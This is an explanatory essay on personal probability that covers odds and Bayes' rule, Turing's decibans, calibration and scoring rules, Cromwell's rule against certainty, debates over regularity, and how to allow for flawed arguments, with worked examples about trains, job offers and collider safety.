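# Uncertainty in personal prediction: why no forecast reaches certainty and how people with the same data come to different estimates

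## Turning evidence into a personal probability

A personal probability, or credence, is a number from 0 to 1 (often written as a percentage) that expresses how strongly a person expects something to happen or to be true. People assign such numbers to elections, medical results, the weather and the progress of artificial intelligence. A personal probability should stay below 100 percent, even when the outcome looks settled. Two careful people who have read the same evidence can reach different figures without either having made a mistake.

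Suppose a departure board lists a train due in ten minutes as on time. A visitor to the city gives it a 95 percent chance of arriving within five minutes of schedule. A daily commuter reading the same board gives it 80 percent, having often seen that board switch from "on time" to "delayed" at the last moment. Both are right not to give it 100 percent, since a signal can fail in the last mile.

### What the number measures

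Words like "could" and "likely" express a personal probability less well than a number does. The statistician David Spiegelhalter warns in Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist* that they mislead. Scott Alexander points out in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* that people reaching Pluto by 2050 and people reaching the Andromeda Galaxy by then are both "very unlikely", yet nobody thinks the two are equally unlikely.

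Most of the questions on which people want a forecast concern one person, one election or one technology. Many people learn at school that a probability is a long-run frequency, the share of cases in which something happens. This definition works for dice and for balls in an urn, but it works badly for events that happen once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* points out that a coin tossed once comes up heads in either 0 or 100 percent of its tosses, however fair it is. Richard von Mises, who defended the frequency view, accepted the consequence and held that "probability of death" has no meaning when it refers to one person.

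A personal probability avoids the problem because it measures a person's expectation. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti defined it by a price. Your probability for an event is the price at which you would as soon buy as sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone at 31 percent would pay up to 31 cents for a ticket worth a dollar. (People who hate gambling may refuse at any price, so it is better to ask what price they think fair.)

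Treating probabilities as betting prices also shows when they are inconsistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of someone who assigns 75 percent to a claim and 30 percent to its opposite. They would pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false, so they would lose $5 either way. But consistency still allows very different estimates, such as 75 and 25 percent or 1 and 99 percent.

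De Finetti also wrote that probability does not exist. Costa (2026), in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said “Probability Does Not Exist”*, interprets this as denying only that probability is an objective property of the world, as mass is. *Why probability probably doesn’t exist* (2025) quotes Spiegelhalter's similar view that even the probability in a weather forecast is constructed from judgement and often from doubtful assumptions.

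Alexander argues that a forecaster's record can justify a probability for a one-off event, even though the event can't be repeated and counted like draws from an urn. Samotsvety, a team of leading forecasters, gives probabilities for many unrelated one-off questions, and about 17 percent of the things it rates at 17 percent happen. This is a good answer to a critic who suspects such figures are made up, provided the questions settle within a few years. It is weaker for questions about the end of the century, on which nobody has a record yet, and Alexander grants that people treat probabilities about AI as more tentative than probabilities about tomorrow's rain.

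Two people can give the same probability but revise it differently when new evidence arrives. Someone who knows a coin is fair and someone who considers every possible bias equally likely both give heads a 50 percent chance on the first toss. After ten heads in a row, the first person still gives heads 50 percent on the next toss, while the second should give it about 92 percent. The second estimate follows from Laplace's rule of succession, which says that after N successes in a row, the probability of another is (N + 1)/(N + 2).

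### Odds and Bayes' rule

Evidence is much easier to handle as odds than as percentages. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 10 percent is 1:9 and 50 percent is 1:1. Dividing the first number by the sum of both converts odds back to a probability, so odds of 4:9 are 4/13, or about 31 percent.

Two more terms are needed. The prior is the probability a person holds before taking a given piece of evidence into account. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false (the University of Dundee's *Bayes’ rule* gives "Bayes factor" as another name for it). Bayes' rule connects them:

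**new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio**

Suppose a firm makes an offer to 10 percent of the people it interviews. It phones the referees of 80 percent of those who will get an offer and 20 percent of those it will turn down, so a call is four times as likely if an offer is coming. One applicant learns that the firm has phoned her referees. Out of 100 interviewees, the firm makes these calls for about 8 of the 10 who will get an offer and about 18 of the 90 who will not. She is one of these 26 people, so her probability of an offer is 8 out of 26, or about 31 percent. Bayes' rule gives the same result by multiplying the initial odds of 1:9 by 4 to get 4:9.

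Many people expect a higher number because they read four to one as 80 percent, which is correct only for someone who started at even odds. A person can catch this mistake by checking whether the answer would change with a different base rate, meaning how often the outcome occurred in comparable past cases. If it would not, the calculation has left out the base rate.

Choosing which past cases are comparable takes judgement, and sometimes there are none to count. Turing worked through such a case in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a Second World War paper that appeared in a typeset edition in 2015. Three intercepted messages of a new kind all have V as their 17th letter and G as their 18th, which could be a rule of the cipher or chance. Turing put the prior probability of a rule at about 1 in 5,000,000, the product of two admitted guesses and one rough calculation. But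 if the letters were random, all three messages would have these letters in these positions only once in 676³ times, or about once in 309 million. The odds are therefore about 60:1 in favour of a rule. Had the prior been three times too high, they would still have been 20:1, because strong evidence can make up for a poor prior in a way that weak evidence can't.

Turing then called the whole argument "to some extent fallacious" because it compared a permanent rule with pure chance and left out other explanations, such as a pair of letters fixed for that day only. This is a common mistake in calculating a likelihood ratio. The probability of the evidence if the claim is false has to account for every way the claim could be false, including those that would produce the same evidence.

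With several pieces of evidence, the ratios multiply, and it is often easier to add their logarithms. Turing measured log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, in decibans. Adding ten decibans multiplies the odds by ten. In one of his examples, which used statistics he admitted were probably wrong, one man in five dies of heart failure, which is odds of 1:4, or −6 decibans. For a particular man, Turing added 4.3 decibans because he died in bed, 3.8 because his father died of heart failure, and 10 because his bedroom was on the ground floor. The total is about 12 decibans, or odds of 16:1, which is a 94 percent probability that the man died of heart failure.

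| Probability | Odds | Log-odds (decibans) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1:9 | −9.5 |
| 31% | 4:9 | −3.5 |
| 50% | 1:1 | 0 |
| 90% | 9:1 | +9.5 |
| 99% | 99:1 | +20 |
| 99.9% | 999:1 | +30 |

Psyche's *How to think like a Bayesian* recommends odds over percentages for very rare events. The bottom two rows are a case in point: 99 and 99.9 percent look like neighbours, yet getting from one to the other takes evidence worth a factor of ten. (No finite amount of evidence reaches 100 percent, where the odds are infinite.)

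Adding pieces of evidence is only safe when they are independent, meaning that once you know whether the claim is true, learning one piece doesn't change the probability of another. Suppose a referee tells the applicant about the phone call, and then a colleague who heard about it from the same referee tells her too. If she multiplies her odds by four both times, she gets 16:9, or 64 percent, by counting one call twice. The usual sign of this mistake is an estimate that rises each time the same news is repeated.

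### Calibration and the two scores

Whether or not the offer comes, the result won't prove that 31 percent was right or wrong. A record of many forecasts gives better evidence because it can show calibration, which is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. In the example from *Proper Scoring Rules*, it snows on 90 percent of the days for which the forecast gave a 90 percent chance of snow.

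Calibration alone is not enough to judge a forecaster. *RCProb* (2026) notes that uninformative probabilities can also have a small calibration error. For example, someone who gives each of the firm's 100 interviewees a 10 percent chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish between them. Giving 31 percent to the 26 whose referees got a call and 3 percent to the other 74 is also calibrated, and far more useful. Telling these two forecasters apart requires a score for each forecast.

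The Brier score is the squared gap between forecast and outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. For a forecast of 31 percent:

- if the offer comes, (1 − 0.31)² = 0.48; if it doesn't, (0 − 0.31)² = 0.10.

A person who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25 every time, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) uses as a benchmark for an unskilled predictor. For the 100 interviewees, a flat 10 percent forecast for everyone averages 0.090, and the forecasts that distinguish better between them average 0.075.

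The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is zero at best and otherwise negative, so closer to zero is better. With natural logarithms:

- if the offer comes, ln(0.31) = −1.17; if it doesn't, ln(0.69) = −0.37.

The sign convention for these scores varies by author. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, put a minus sign in front of the logarithm so that lower is better for both the Brier score and the log score. They trace the Brier score to 1950 and the log score to 1952, and note that Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score. Both are large public forecasting sites.

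Both scores are "proper", which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. For example, a forecast of 31 percent for each of the 26 people whose referees got a call gives an average Brier score of 0.21. Ignoring the call and staying at 10 percent worsens the score to 0.26. Counting the call twice raises the forecast to 64 percent and worsens the score to 0.32.

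The Brier and log scores penalize confident mistakes differently. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, imagines a football match between Brazil and Ghana in which one forecaster puts 100 percent on a draw and Brazil wins. That forecaster gets the worst possible Brier score, which is still finite, and a log score of minus infinity.

### Shared data and shared evidence

Suppose the applicant mentions the phone call to a friend who used to work at the firm and knows that it phones the referees of everyone it interviews. For the friend, the call is equally likely whether or not an offer is coming, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the friend's estimate stays at 10 percent. The applicant's estimate is 31 percent, even though both have the same news and have applied the rule correctly.

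Two people can share a piece of data but differ in their total evidence, which is everything a person knows that bears on the question. Turing gave the example of estimating whether Hitler would live to 70. If 20 percent of men live to 70, someone who knows only that Hitler is a man should give him a 20 percent chance. Someone who also knows that he is 52 should say 50 percent, if half of 52-year-old men reach 70. The two people could be using the same life table, and their estimates would still differ by 30 percentage points.

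Philosophers hold that a person's probability should take into account all the relevant evidence at their disposal, a rule stated in *In Defense of the Requirement of Total Evidence* (2022). *The Requirement of Total Evidence* (2022) calls this rule a mainstay of Bayesian epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies how credences should change with evidence. Turing wrote that estimating from all the evidence can be so hard that it may be better to use a part of it from which one can actually calculate. His advice is compatible with the rule, since the rule describes an ideal and he was addressing what people can do in practice. But people who can't use all their evidence have to choose which part to use, and they will not all choose the same part.

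The friend can close the gap with one sentence about the firm's habits. A lot of background knowledge is harder to share. Someone who has followed AI for twenty years interprets a new chart of test results using memories of earlier charts, broken promises and surprises, and could not write most of them down. Philosophers disagree about whether two people with exactly the same total evidence could still reasonably differ. Some think the evidence always fixes a single figure, while others, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, allow any consistent starting point.

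A forecaster's work, then, goes roughly in this order:

1. Write the question so that a stranger could settle it later, with a date.
2. Find a base rate and turn it into odds.
3. For each independent piece of evidence, estimate the likelihood ratio and multiply.
4. Turn the odds back into a probability.
5. Allow for the chance that the data or the reasoning is wrong.
6. Choose how extreme a figure to state.
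7. Compare it with other people's figures, find out where the difference comes from, and decide whether to move.
8. Write the figure down, and score it when the answer is known.

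## Why a forecast should stop short of 100 percent

Someone who starts below 100 percent and applies Bayes' rule can reach certainty only through evidence that would be strictly impossible if the claim were false, and such evidence is rare outside mathematics. Starting at 100 percent is worse, because no later evidence can lower the estimate.

### Cromwell's rule

Under Bayes' rule, no evidence can lower a forecast of 100 percent. Suppose one commuter is certain the 8:15 train will run, and another gives it a 99.9 percent chance, or odds of 999:1. The board then changes to "cancelled", which it shows 10,000 times as often for trains that aren't coming as for trains that are. The second commuter's odds drop to 999:10,000, or a probability of about 9 percent. The first commuter had put the chance of a cancellation at zero, and zero multiplied by 10,000 is still zero, so their forecast stays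 at 100 percent.

Stronger evidence couldn't raise a probability of zero, because the probability that a claim is true and that some piece of evidence turns up can't be higher than the probability that the claim is true. If the commuter had also been certain that the board would never show "cancelled", the calculation would divide zero by zero and give no answer.

It follows that a forecaster should avoid priors of 0 and 1 except for statements that are true or false by logic. The statistician Dennis Lindley called this advice Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Lindley's example was the idea that the moon is made of green cheese. He would give it a small probability, even if only one in a million, because otherwise astronauts could return with samples of the cheese and fail to change your mind. With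 a prior of one in a million, samples that were a billion times more likely to come from a cheese moon than from a rocky one would raise the odds from about 1:1,000,000 to 1,000:1.

The philosopher David Lewis thought that a reasonable person must start out by giving every possibility some chance, because anyone who doesn't will refuse to believe some things whatever the evidence. In *Humility and Complexity*, Greco (2025) quotes both Lewis and David Christensen, who argues that because people make mistakes, even someone who has never made one in balancing a chequebook can't be certain of not having made one this time.

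Another argument against certainty comes from betting. By de Finetti's definition, someone at 100 percent should think it fair to pay a dollar for a ticket that pays a dollar if the forecast comes true. They can't gain from this and might lose the dollar. John Kemeny and Abner Shimony used bets of this kind in 1955 to argue against such extreme probabilities, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But a possible loss is much milder than the sure loss that comes from inconsistent probabilities, and *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences* (Easwaran, 2014) describes a way to refuse the ticket while staying at 100 percent. A person's probability commits them to buying below that price and selling above it. At exactly that price they can decide on other grounds, such as the fact that one side of the bet can only lose. This seems right to me as a matter of logic, so the argument from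 learning is the better reason to avoid certainty.

### Infinite odds and infinite penalties

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, argues against certainty in *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities*, on Read the Sequences. He follows the physicist E. T. Jaynes in using log-odds, measured in decibels, which Turing called decibans. Going from 99.99 percent (40 decibels) to 99.999 percent (50 decibels) takes 10 decibels of evidence, while going from 50.2 to 50.3 percent takes only about 0.02, even though the second gap looks larger. A hundred independent pieces of evidence, each ten times likelier if the claim is true than if it is false, would add 1,000 decibels, but 100 percent would still be infinitely far away.

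Distance on the log-odds scale measures the evidence a person needs to move from one belief to another. A probability of 1 is infinite log-odds, so someone who says 100 percent about next year's election is claiming more evidence than anyone could collect. The argument depends on this link to evidence. Changing the scale doesn't prove anything by itself, because both forms express the same belief, and a mathematician could reply that 1 is an ordinary number.

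If the claim turns out false, the log score is minus infinity, as it was for MacKay's football forecaster. Now take someone who believes 99.9 percent and is tempted to round up:

| Forecast | Log score if it happens | Log score if it doesn't | Expected Brier score at a true 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | −0.001 | −6.9 | 0.000999 |
| 100% | 0 | minus infinity | 0.001000 |

Under the logarithmic score, rounding a forecast of 99.9 percent up to 100 gains a thousandth of a point if the event happens. If it doesn't, the forecaster's average falls to minus infinity, and no later forecast can raise it. Under the Brier score, the same rounding worsens the score by a millionth of a point on average if the true probability is 99.9 percent. A forecaster who cares only about the Brier score then has very little reason to avoid 100 percent, so the argument from scoring depends heavily on which score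 is used.

### Logic and arithmetic

One objection is that probability theory requires some statements to have a probability of 1. For example, "It will rain tomorrow or it won't" covers every possibility, and under the axioms the probabilities of all the possibilities add up to 1.

Yudkowsky accepts that his proposal to drop 0 and 1 conflicts with this part of the theory. He notes that even a die isn't certain to show a number from 1 to 6, since it might land on its edge or a meteor might hit it. Adding a category for everything one hasn't considered brings the total back to 1, but he would prefer a theory that didn't need it, though he doesn't provide one. Forecasters can manage without such a theory, since Lindley's exception for logic already allows certainty about "rain or no rain", and that certainty doesn't help anyone predict whether it will rain.

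The axioms of probability assign probability 1 to every logical truth, including those nobody has worked out yet. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience, and no person meets it. Someone who multiplies two six-digit numbers by hand shouldn't be certain of their answer, even though the correct one follows from the rules of arithmetic, because they could have made a mistake.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Einstein's 1915 discovery that his new theory of general relativity implied an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had known about the oddity for at least fifty years, so Einstein had made no new observation, yet he rightly became more confident in the theory. One explanation is that he learned that the theory logically implies the oddity. But he could learn this only if he had previously given it a probability below 100 percent, and the axioms of probability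 require 100 percent for logical truths. Bas van Fraassen has argued that the explanation contradicts the axioms its defenders start from. Others reply that the axioms describe an ideal that people can approach without reaching.

People still disagree about whether Cromwell's rule should extend to logic and arithmetic. I think it helps to distinguish a mathematical statement from a person's report of it. "53 is prime" can have probability 1 within mathematics, even though there is always some chance that a tired person has misread 51 as 53.

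### Possible outcomes with probability zero

Some possible events seem to have a probability of exactly zero. Easwaran imagines a dart that is equally likely to land anywhere on a board, and asks how likely the dart's exact centre is to hit the vertical line through the middle of the board. The chance of landing in a strip around the line is 1 percent if the strip is a hundredth of the board's width, and one in a million if it is a millionth. The line lies inside every such strip, however narrow, so the probability of hitting it must be smaller than any positive fraction, yet the dart could land on it. If that probability is zero, "the dart will miss the line" has probability 1 and could still be false.

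In philosophy, regularity is the rule that everything possible should get a probability above zero. Lewis and Brian Skyrms tried to preserve it in 1980 with infinitesimals, numbers greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. Abraham Robinson had shown in the 1960s that a consistent number system could contain them. Under their proposal, the line on the dartboard would have an infinitesimal probability.

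Timothy Williamson argued in 2007 that infinitesimals don't solve the problem. His example is a fair coin tossed forever, where x is the probability that every toss lands heads. This requires the first toss to land heads, which has a probability of 1/2, and all the later tosses to land heads too. The later tosses are themselves an endless series of fair tosses, so their probability of all landing heads should also be x. That gives x = x/2, and the only number equal to half of itself is zero, even if infinitesimals are allowed.

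The second use of x is the step most open to attack. In *Timothy Williamson's coin-flipping argument* (2019), Howson traces it to the premise that the two endless series must have the same probability because they have the same structure. A defender of infinitesimals can deny this. The tosses from the second onward can all be heads whether the first toss was heads or tails, so this outcome could be exactly twice as likely as heads on every toss. In *Regularity and infinitely tossed coins* (2016), Howson had already rejected the assumption that shifting the series by one toss leaves the probability unchanged, and concluded that regularity survives.

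Hofweber (2014), in *Cardinality Arguments*, examines another objection to infinitesimals, that they only move the problem to larger infinities, where events with the lowest possible probability can happen again. Hajek, in *Is Strict Coherence Coherent?*, argues that regularity conflicts with the usual theory of rational choice. As Greco summarizes the difficulty, one can coherently imagine a gamble whose expected payoff is infinite. If every coherent story must get some positive probability, then ordering tea has a tiny chance of leading to that gamble, which makes tea infinitely valuable. Coffee is infinitely valuable for the same reason, so the theory can no longer help anyone choose between them.

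Easwaran himself accepts a probability of zero for the line but denies that zero means impossible. A description of someone's beliefs includes both the possibilities they haven't ruled out and the probabilities they assign to them, and a possibility they haven't ruled out can have a probability of zero. He replies to the argument from learning that some definitions of conditional probability don't require dividing by the probability of the evidence. With one of these, a person can go from zero to a high probability, but only on evidence that itself had a probability of zero.

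That restriction applies to infinitesimals too. Ordinary evidence can't raise an infinitesimal prior to 1 percent, let alone 50, so a forecaster who replaces zero with an infinitesimal is still nearly unable to change the estimate. Ordinary evidence can substantially raise a prior of one in a million, as the green cheese example shows.

Philosophers haven't settled whether every possible event should have a probability above zero, a view called regularity. *Primitive Conditional Probabilities, Subset Relations and Comparative Regularity* (Thong 2023) gives a counterexample to the methods that Easwaran and others use to rank possible events with probability zero above impossible ones. *Not staying regular?* (Thong 2025) shows that four plausible claims about confidence and probability can't all be true. Mancosu and Massas report that powerful new theories of infinitesimals have revived interest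 in defending regularity.

Forecasters don't need to wait for an answer, because nobody can check whether a dart hit a line with no width, or whether tomorrow's temperature will be exactly 20 degrees to infinitely many decimal places. A thermometer that reads to a tenth of a degree can only show that the temperature is within a range about that wide. If every temperature between 10 and 30 degrees is equally likely, a range a tenth of a degree wide has a probability of 0.5 percent.

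So Cromwell's rule holds only in a modest form, for claims about the future that could turn out either way and that somebody could check. A forecaster should give each possible answer an ordinary positive probability, which may be one in a thousand or one in a billion.

### When the evidence is uncertain

Under standard updating, a person becomes certain of whatever she learns. When the job applicant multiplied her odds by four, she gave the phone call to her referees a probability of 1. It would be odd to forbid certainty and still use this rule.

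Lewis could accept this because he applied regularity only to a person's starting probabilities. Greco thinks that restriction is hard to defend. A person can foresee that they may one day become certain of something false, and it would be strange to disregard that danger once they are certain. Certainty also causes trouble when people forget. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man named Bill is certain on March 15, 1989 that he is having spaghetti for dinner, but a year later he has no idea what he ate. Standard updating never lowers a probability of 1, so under it he would stay certain of the spaghetti for life.

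The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a more flexible rule. Its simplest form is for a claim A and uncertain evidence E:

**new P(A) = P(A if E) × new P(E) + P(A if not E) × new P(not E)**

Jeffrey's example was a racehorse called Mudrunner that does very well on muddy courses. To add some numbers, suppose a gambler gives Mudrunner a 60 percent chance on mud and 10 percent on dry ground, and thinks mud is 30 percent likely. Mudrunner's overall chance is then 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7, or 25 percent. The gambler sees a very cloudy sky and raises the chance of mud to 80 percent. Mudrunner's chance becomes 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 50 percent, and the gambler hasn't become certain of anything. Had the gambler treated the mud as a fact, the estimate would have been 60 percent.

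The philosopher C. I. Lewis held that nothing can be probable unless something is certain. Jeffrey disagreed and thought that probabilities could rest on other probabilities, with no certainty beneath them. When Clark Glymour defined a Bayesian as someone who always updates in the standard way, Jeffrey replied in *Bayesianism with a Human Face* that he wasn't a Bayesian by that definition.

The choice of rule often makes little difference. Suppose the applicant is only 90 percent sure that the call came from the right firm. Her chance of an offer is 31 percent if it did and about 3 percent if it didn't, so Jeffrey's rule gives 28 percent instead of 31. The gap widens as the evidence becomes less certain.

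Jeffrey's rule has its own weakness, which Jonathan Weisberg illustrated with a jelly bean. You look at the bean and become more confident that it is red. Then you learn that the lighting is tricky, which ought to make you less confident. But before you looked, the lighting had no bearing on the bean's colour. Jeffrey's rule doesn't change the probabilities conditional on "red" and "not red", so the lighting still has no bearing after you look, and learning about it doesn't lower your confidence.

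A practical way around this is to update on a more cautious description of the evidence, such as "the bean looked red to me". The lighting does affect how likely a bean is to look red when it isn't. Similarly, a traveller should update on "the board showed 'on time'" and leave open whether the train is on time. People can also misread boards, as a strict follower of Jeffrey would point out, but the chance is often small enough to ignore until something suggests otherwise.

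### Rounding up in ordinary speech

A friend who says "I'm 100 percent sure I locked the door" may mean 99.5 percent or better, rounded to a whole number. Taken literally, 100 percent means infinite odds, but nobody hears it that way in conversation, where the rounding is harmless and not worth correcting.

Rounding a forecast up to 100 percent does harm when someone uses the rounded figure in a calculation. Both 99.5 percent and 99.9999 percent round to 100. Suppose two people hold these estimates, and then see evidence that is 1,000 times likelier if the claim is false. The first person's estimate falls from 99.5 percent, or odds of 199:1, to about 17 percent, while the second's falls from 99.9999 percent, or 999,999:1, to about 99.9 percent. A listener who had heard "100 percent" from both could not tell which of them should now change their plans.

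Small doubts also add up. If a plan depends on 200 independent steps and each has a 99.5 percent chance of working, the chance that all 200 work is only about 37 percent. Rounding each step to 100 percent would make the plan look certain to succeed. People who call themselves certain are also wrong more often than they expect. A forecaster who doesn't want to state a precise figure can say "above 99 percent" or give odds. If the figure will be scored, the forecaster has to treat 100 percent as meaning exactly 100 percent.

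### Acting without certainty

A person can act without being certain, because a decision only requires a probability that is high enough for the stakes. Suppose a train to an appointment costs $10, a taxi costs $60, and missing the appointment would cost $500. If the train has a 98 percent chance of running, taking it costs $10 plus 2 percent of $500, or $20 on average, compared with $60 for the taxi. The train is the better choice as long as its chance of running is above 90 percent.

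If missing the appointment would cost $50,000, the threshold rises to 99.9 percent, and at 98 percent the traveller should take the taxi. Higher stakes raise the threshold, though never to 100 percent, and make it worth finding out whether the probability is 98 or 99.95 percent.

Very extreme stakes are a poor test of what someone believes, because people may have reasons to avoid a terrible outcome that don't depend only on its probability. Williamson suggested that a person who is certain should accept a penny in return for agreeing to be tortured if wrong. Almost everyone would refuse, which seems to show that nobody is certain. Easwaran answers that the same reasoning would also rule out probabilities just below 1.

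The taxi calculation treats the taxi's arrival as certain. Every practical calculation leaves out some possibilities in this way. The statistician Leonard Savage wrote that people have to confine their attention to "small worlds", simplified versions of a problem that they can solve, because no one can plan even a picnic for every eventuality. Greco gives the example of a poker player who considers only the 52 standard cards, and so assigns zero probability to an opponent holding a "countess of clovers".

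Greco sees this as an objection to regularity itself, because a limited mind can't assign a probability to every coherent possibility. Reserving 1 percent for "something else" doesn't fully help the poker player, who has no idea what calling a bet would pay if something else were true. Greco thinks open-minded people should instead be ready to replace the small world when it stops fitting. A player who sees a countess of clovers on the table should stop calculating and ask what is going on.

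This is a good objection to asking people to list every possibility, but a yes-or-no forecast doesn't require a list. "The train won't run" covers strikes, floods and causes nobody has thought of. The commuter can estimate its probability from how often trains have failed to run, whatever the reason. If strikes and floods account for 0.3 percent of services and all cancellations together for 0.5 percent, the remaining 0.2 percent is a reasonable allowance for everything else.

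## Allowing for a mistaken argument or model

Allowing for events that might stop a train, such as strikes and floods, doesn't account for possible mistakes in a commuter's reasoning. Suppose railway records show that the 8:15 fails to run on one weekday in 1,000, and a commuter concludes that it has a 99.9 percent chance of running tomorrow. That figure is right if the records apply to tomorrow, but the timetable may have changed, or the commuter may have read the wrong column.

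The figure to state is an average over both cases:

**P(X) = P(X if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(X if it is not) × P(not sound)**

Say the commuter is 95 percent sure that the argument is sound, and would give the train 60 percent without it. The formula then gives 0.999 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.05, or about 97.9 percent. The odds have dropped from 999:1 to about 47:1. (This is Jeffrey's rule again, with "the argument is sound" as the uncertain evidence.)

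Nearly all of the remaining doubt comes from the chance that the argument is unsound. Even if the records had shown no cancellations and the argument had given 100 percent, the forecast would only rise to 98 percent. Checking the argument helps much more, because if the new timetable raises the chance that the argument is sound to 99 percent, the forecast rises to 99.5 percent.

If an argument for a claim fails, the probability of the claim should be roughly what the person would have given before meeting the argument. People often use zero instead, as if the failure proved the claim false. With zero in place of 60 percent, the commuter would get 94.9 percent, which is too low, since most trains run whether or not anyone has read the records properly. The chance that an argument is flawed should be estimated from past errors, not from how convincing the argument feels. If 2 of the last 40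 arguments that looked sound to you turned out to be flawed, 5 percent is a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that the next one is flawed.

### How often arguments fail

Alexander (2010), in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, distinguishes the confidence a model produces from the lower confidence a person should have after allowing for the possibility that the model is flawed. Alexander imagines an election model that gives the incumbent more than 999,999,999 chances in a billion of winning. To add some numbers, suppose one such model in 10,000 contains a serious mistake, and the incumbent has an even chance when it does. The incumbent then has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of losing, which is more than 50,000 times the chance the model gives.

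In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) apply the same reasoning to catastrophes. They imagine a report that puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. If the report has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the disaster has a one in a thousand chance of happening if the report is flawed, the overall probability is just over one in a million. The same chance of a flaw would hardly change an estimate of 10 percent.

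To estimate the chance of a flaw, they divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. For an asteroid that might hit the Earth, the theory could be Newtonian mechanics. The model consists of the asteroid's position, speed and mass, along with choices such as whether to include the other planets. The calculations turn the model into a probability. A theory or model doesn't have to be exactly true, only accurate enough for the question, which Ord and colleagues call "adequate". This gives:

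**P(sound) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate if the theory is) × P(calculations correct)**

With 99, 97 and 99 percent, for example, the product is 95 percent, the commuter's figure.

Each kind of failure has happened. Lord Kelvin estimated from the Earth's rate of heat loss that it was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory was wrong because it left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody yet knew about. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers understood the physics but left the reactions of one ingredient, lithium-7, out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

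Estimating how often such errors occur is harder. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones. They treat this as a minimum, since many flawed papers are never retracted. For calculation errors, they use hospital records, in which 1 to 2 percent of drug administrations have the wrong dose. They suggest one mistake per 1,000 simple calculations as a reasonable guess for risk analysts. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in about 11 percent of statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying.

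None of these figures measures how often a risk assessment reaches the wrong conclusion. The retraction rate is probably too low an estimate and the 11 percent too high, because most rounding errors don't change a paper's conclusion. But even the lowest figure is far above one in a billion.

### The Large Hadron Collider

Before the Large Hadron Collider opened near Geneva, some people feared that its collisions could create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Critics of RHIC, an older American collider, had feared that it might produce "strange matter" that converts ordinary matter into more of itself. A 1999 analysis put the strange-matter risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. Its argument had about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues calculate that if each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 percent, more than a million times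 the stated risk.

The safety case for RHIC had a flaw. Cosmic rays produce similar collisions all the time, and the Earth's survival seemed to show that they were harmless. In 2005, when RHIC had already been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people could never find that their own planet had been destroyed, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it looks. Their corrected estimate of the risk was still below one in a trillion per year, which shows that a flawed safety argument can have a true conclusion.

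The safety analysis for the new collider used several arguments in sequence. Established theories predict that any small black hole would evaporate at once. If it didn't, it would probably keep its electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have revealed the danger. If both arguments failed, fast-growing black holes would have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues praise this design because each argument covers some of the cases in which the previous one fails.

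Ord and colleagues still thought it wasn't enough. The end of the world would kill at least 6.5 billion people, the population at the time. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, the chance of disaster would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent, and they saw no good argument for a figure that low. They concluded that the safety report shouldn't settle the question, and asked for a wider group of experts to estimate the missing numbers.

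The 0.15 percent is the weak point, because nobody knows how likely a collider is to destroy the Earth if the reasons for thinking it safe are wrong. In the imaginary one-in-a-billion report, Ord and colleagues used 0.1 percent instead, which would just pass the test. So their calculation shows that the published argument couldn't justify an extremely small number by itself, not that the collider was dangerous. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, one of the physicists behind the safety analysis, spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. At that level, practically all the risk comes from the possibility that the analysis is mistaken.

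### Can the discounts go on forever?

If the 95 percent is itself a guess, discounting it, then discounting that discount, and so on would eventually leave the railway records with no influence on the estimate. A commuter who kept averaging the latest figure with 60 percent, giving 60 percent a weight of 5 percent each time, would be down to 84 percent after ten rounds and would eventually settle at 60.

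This mistakenly counts the same doubt many times. The chance that the argument is unsound should already include every way it could fail, so the discount applies once. Being unsure of the 95 percent doesn't change the forecast. If the true figure is equally likely to be 90 or 100 percent, it averages 95, and the forecast is still 97.9 percent.

Ord and colleagues apply the same test to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and people should take the one-in-a-billion report at face value. The remaining 10 percent chance that one in a million is the better figure still raises the average to about one in 10 million. Doubting the correction moves the estimate only part of the way back toward one in a billion, and each further doubt moves it less.

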